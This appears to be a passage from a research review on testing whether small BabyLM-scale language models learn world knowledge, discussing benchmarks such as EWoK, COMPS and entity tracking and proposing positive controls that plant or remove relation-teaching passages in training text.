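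COMPS tests what a model knows about concepts. According to Charpentier and colleagues, it uses made-up words to test whether a model infers that a new concept has the properties of its category. For example, after the text says that a dax is a bird and a wug is a fish, a model should assign a higher probability to "a dax has feathers" than to "a wug has feathers". The models trained on 10 million words score only 51–54%, and those trained on 100 million score 56–60%. COMPS compares the probabilities of two sentences, as BLiMP does, so a quirk in EWoK's scoring rule can't explain why scores are low on both COMPS and EWoK at 10 million words.

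The COMPS average combines questions about plain properties, questions about inheritance, and questions with distracting concepts. Separate scores for each kind would help show whether a model doesn't know that birds have feathers, or knows this but can't apply it to a "dax" that it is told is a bird.

Entity tracking should isolate the ability to follow changes described in a text. A passage lists the contents of several numbered boxes, then describes someone moving things in and out, and the model has to identify what one box now contains. The original test required the model to write the answer. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers changed it to a choice among five continuations, so the model no longer has to produce an answer. Charpentier and colleagues used the box's earlier contents, the contents of a neighbouring box or the result of the latest move as wrong answers, and they also added,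 removed or swapped objects at random.

Entity-tracking scores are hard to trust. If the test worked, a low score would suggest that a model can't keep track of a situation, which would explain failures on EWoK items about turning. But GPT-BERT scores higher when trained on 10 million words than on 100 million, and the highest score in the table, from the masked model AMLM Hard Decay, is about the same as the scores of untrained masked models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that models that had fallen to near chance on BLiMP still beat their baseline on entity tracking, with a best score of 36.0% against 28.1%. Charpentier and colleagues also found that scores in the Strict track tended to start high, drop and then rise again during training. An initial scoring bias that fades as the model learns would produce the high start and the drop.

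GlobalPIQA also tests everyday physical knowledge, covering practical actions and the uses of objects. Yang and colleagues report that ten leading models trained on 10 million words scored between 36.1% and 40.7%, with chance at 37.5%. This agrees with the EWoK results, but the English test has only 203 questions, so guessers would typically score from 31% to 44%.

### Reasoning tests written for child-scale models

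Tests designed for small language models might avoid some of the obstacles in tests designed for larger ones. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) adapts 19 tasks from developmental psychology, including tasks on false beliefs, cause and effect, and whether a row of objects still has the same number after someone disturbs it. GPT-5.2 wrote one multiple-choice question per task and ten variants of each, which Dhole checked and edited. Dhole tested BabyLM's GPT-2 baselines, trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and counted the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer.

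The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gives averages of 28.2% and 40.7%. Dhole concluded that more training data helped with several causal and physical tasks. The model trained on more data got all 11 questions on physical cause and effect right, while the other got five. Neither got any right on class inclusion, which asks, for instance, whether there are more dogs or more animals. A revised version from March gives averages of 52.2% and 53.6%, a difference of only three questions out of 209.

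Even the larger gap would be hard to interpret. Dhole doesn't state how many answers each question has, so the chance level is unclear. The 11 questions in a task are also variants of one original, and a model seems to get them right or wrong together. In the first version, the 10-million-word model got every question wrong in five of the 19 tasks. Random guessing among four answers would do that in about one task. The benchmark may therefore provide little more independent evidence than 19 questions would.

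*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small models can detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant. Charpentier and colleagues report that models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words still did much worse than children. This suggests that the models have difficulty with more than the kind of item EWoK uses.

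### An easy item the model should pass

Researchers could create a positive control without new training by keeping EWoK's targets and making the contexts easier in steps. For example, every step could use the targets "The cup is moving toward the ground" and "The cup is moving away from the ground".

| Context 1 | Context 2 | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is moving toward the ground. | The cup is moving away from the ground. | Repeat what it has just read |
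| The cup is falling. | The cup is rising. | Match two descriptions of one movement |
| Maria dropped the cup. | Maria lifted the cup. | Work out the result of an action |

A model can pass the first row with any tendency to repeat earlier words. If a model scored 50% on that row, the test could not detect even the simplest use of context in that model, and the model's ordinary EWoK score would be no evidence about its world knowledge. A model that passed the first row but failed the second would be unable to connect "falling" with "toward the ground". A model that failed only the third would have trouble inferring the result of an action.

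In Hu and Frank's terms, these steps mostly reduce the task's difficulty, so success on an easier row doesn't prove that the model could answer the original item. Rewriting the third row as speech to a child, such as "Uh-oh! Maria dropped the cup!", would reduce the task demands instead.

### Planting the knowledge

Passing the first row shows only that the test can detect copying. To find out whether it can detect knowledge, researchers need a small model that certainly has some. The surest way to get one is to train a model on text that plainly explains one relation but contains none of the test items. They can then check whether its score rises on the items about that relation.

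For left and right, researchers could replace 100,000 words of a 10-million-word corpus with short passages such as "Mia faced the door. She turned left, so now the door was on her right." Pianos would appear elsewhere in the corpus but never in a passage about turning, so a test question about turning near a piano would require the model to apply the relation to a new object. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses a similar split with simple images and captions. Its models learn "left of" and "right of" from some objects and are then tested on pairs of other objects.

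Training two more models would make the result much clearer. One would train on passages with the same words but random outcomes, so that a left turn put the door on the right only half the time, and the other on passages with the true outcomes reversed. If EWoK detects the relation, scores on the turning items should be well above 50% for the correctly taught model, near 50% for the model trained on random outcomes, and well below 50% for the model taught the reverse, a pattern that familiarity with the words alone couldn't produce.

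This experiment needs far fewer items than a search for a small effect. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons right about 99% of the time, whereas a model that guessed would do so about 2% of the time. EWoK has only 49 templates for all its spatial relations, so researchers might still have to write new templates about turning.

If a model trained on the planted passages passes, the test can detect this relation in a model of that size. An ordinary model's near-chance score on the same items is then good evidence that it didn't learn the relation as firmly from its own training text. Repeating the experiment would also give the detection rate for the opening calculation. If 18 of 20 models trained on planted passages passed, the rate would be about 90%. That rate would probably be too high for knowledge picked up from scattered remarks, so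 researchers should also try planting fewer and less explicit passages.

### When a planted model fails

Failure is harder to interpret, because either the test missed the knowledge or the model never learned it in a usable form. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show how easily this second problem can occur. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

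| Biographies in the training text, per person | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, with the facts in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, with the facts in different orders | 96.6 |

A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but still couldn't answer questions about it. Probes showed that the model had tied each person's employer to all the preceding sentences rather than to the person. Given the start of a biography, the probes could hardly identify the employer until just before the employer's name was due. When the model was trained on varied biographies of each person, the probes could identify the employer almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

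Planted passages should therefore state the relation in many ways. Yang and colleagues found something similar at BabyLM's scale. They added passages to the training text, each with either an exact copy or a restatement in other words, then measured how much a passage helped the model predict words that appeared in a restatement but not in the passage. Compared with a model that had neither addition, training on restatements multiplied the passage's boost to the probability of the right word by about 2.2, while training on exact copies reduced it by about the same factor. Unrelated passages showed little change, so the effect came from the content.

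Researchers could distinguish the two readings of a failure by first testing the planted model on new sentences in the style of the planted passages. If it fails those, it hasn't learned the relation, and researchers can't conclude anything about EWoK from the experiment. If it passes them but fails the EWoK items, it has learned the relation, but EWoK's wording or scoring keeps the test from detecting it. That result would be the strongest evidence for the elicitation explanation.

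The planted model should also have the same architecture as the model being tested. Allen-Zhu and Li found that masked models usually couldn't answer questions about the biographies, even after training on varied text, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words. A next-word model would therefore be a poor control for a masked model that failed the test.

### How close published experiments come

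Invented biographies are a good test of recall because no fact in them follows from any other, which is why *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses them. For the same reason, they can't show whether a model has learned a rule it can apply to new people. Some world-knowledge questions require such a rule, such as that anyone who faces a piano and then turns left will have it on their right.

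Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, gave text-only models the positions of objects in a picture and tested whether they could judge statements using relations such as "left of" or "below". The positions didn't help when the models trained only on the small original dataset. After also training on a large synthetic dataset, the models beat systems that could see the pictures, and to some extent they handled relations missing from the synthetic text. So language models can learn such relations from synthetic text, at least when it includes coordinates. However, EWoK includes no coordinates, and these models were trained for the task, whereas EWoK answers can be read from a model's ordinary probabilities.

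Wasserman and Beauchemin gave their French model Wikipedia text related to EWoK, but this can't serve as a failed positive control, because they didn't plant particular relations in the text and the test items were probably in English.

### Taking the evidence out

Researchers can also remove text from the training data. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) calls the general approach "controlled rearing", which means changing that data while keeping the model the same. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies it to grammar by deleting every sentence containing a given construction and testing the model on that construction in BLiMP. Accuracy fell only a little, so even small models must have learned much of the grammar from indirect evidence.

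Removing relevant passages from the training data would be pointless for a model that already scores 50% on EWoK, since that is chance level. But it could show where GPT-BERT's 77.2% on social interactions comes from. If the score stayed the same without any passages in which someone helps or hinders someone else, the model would have to be relying on less direct evidence. If it dropped to 50%, those passages were necessary, though they might have taught the model only which words go together.

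Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered training need several training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) repeated the grammar experiment's unfiltered training with five models and matched the published accuracy to within about a point on nine of the 13 constructions it lists. On one of the others, the five models averaged 8.3 points above the published accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so a single filtered model could easily gain or lose that much by chance.
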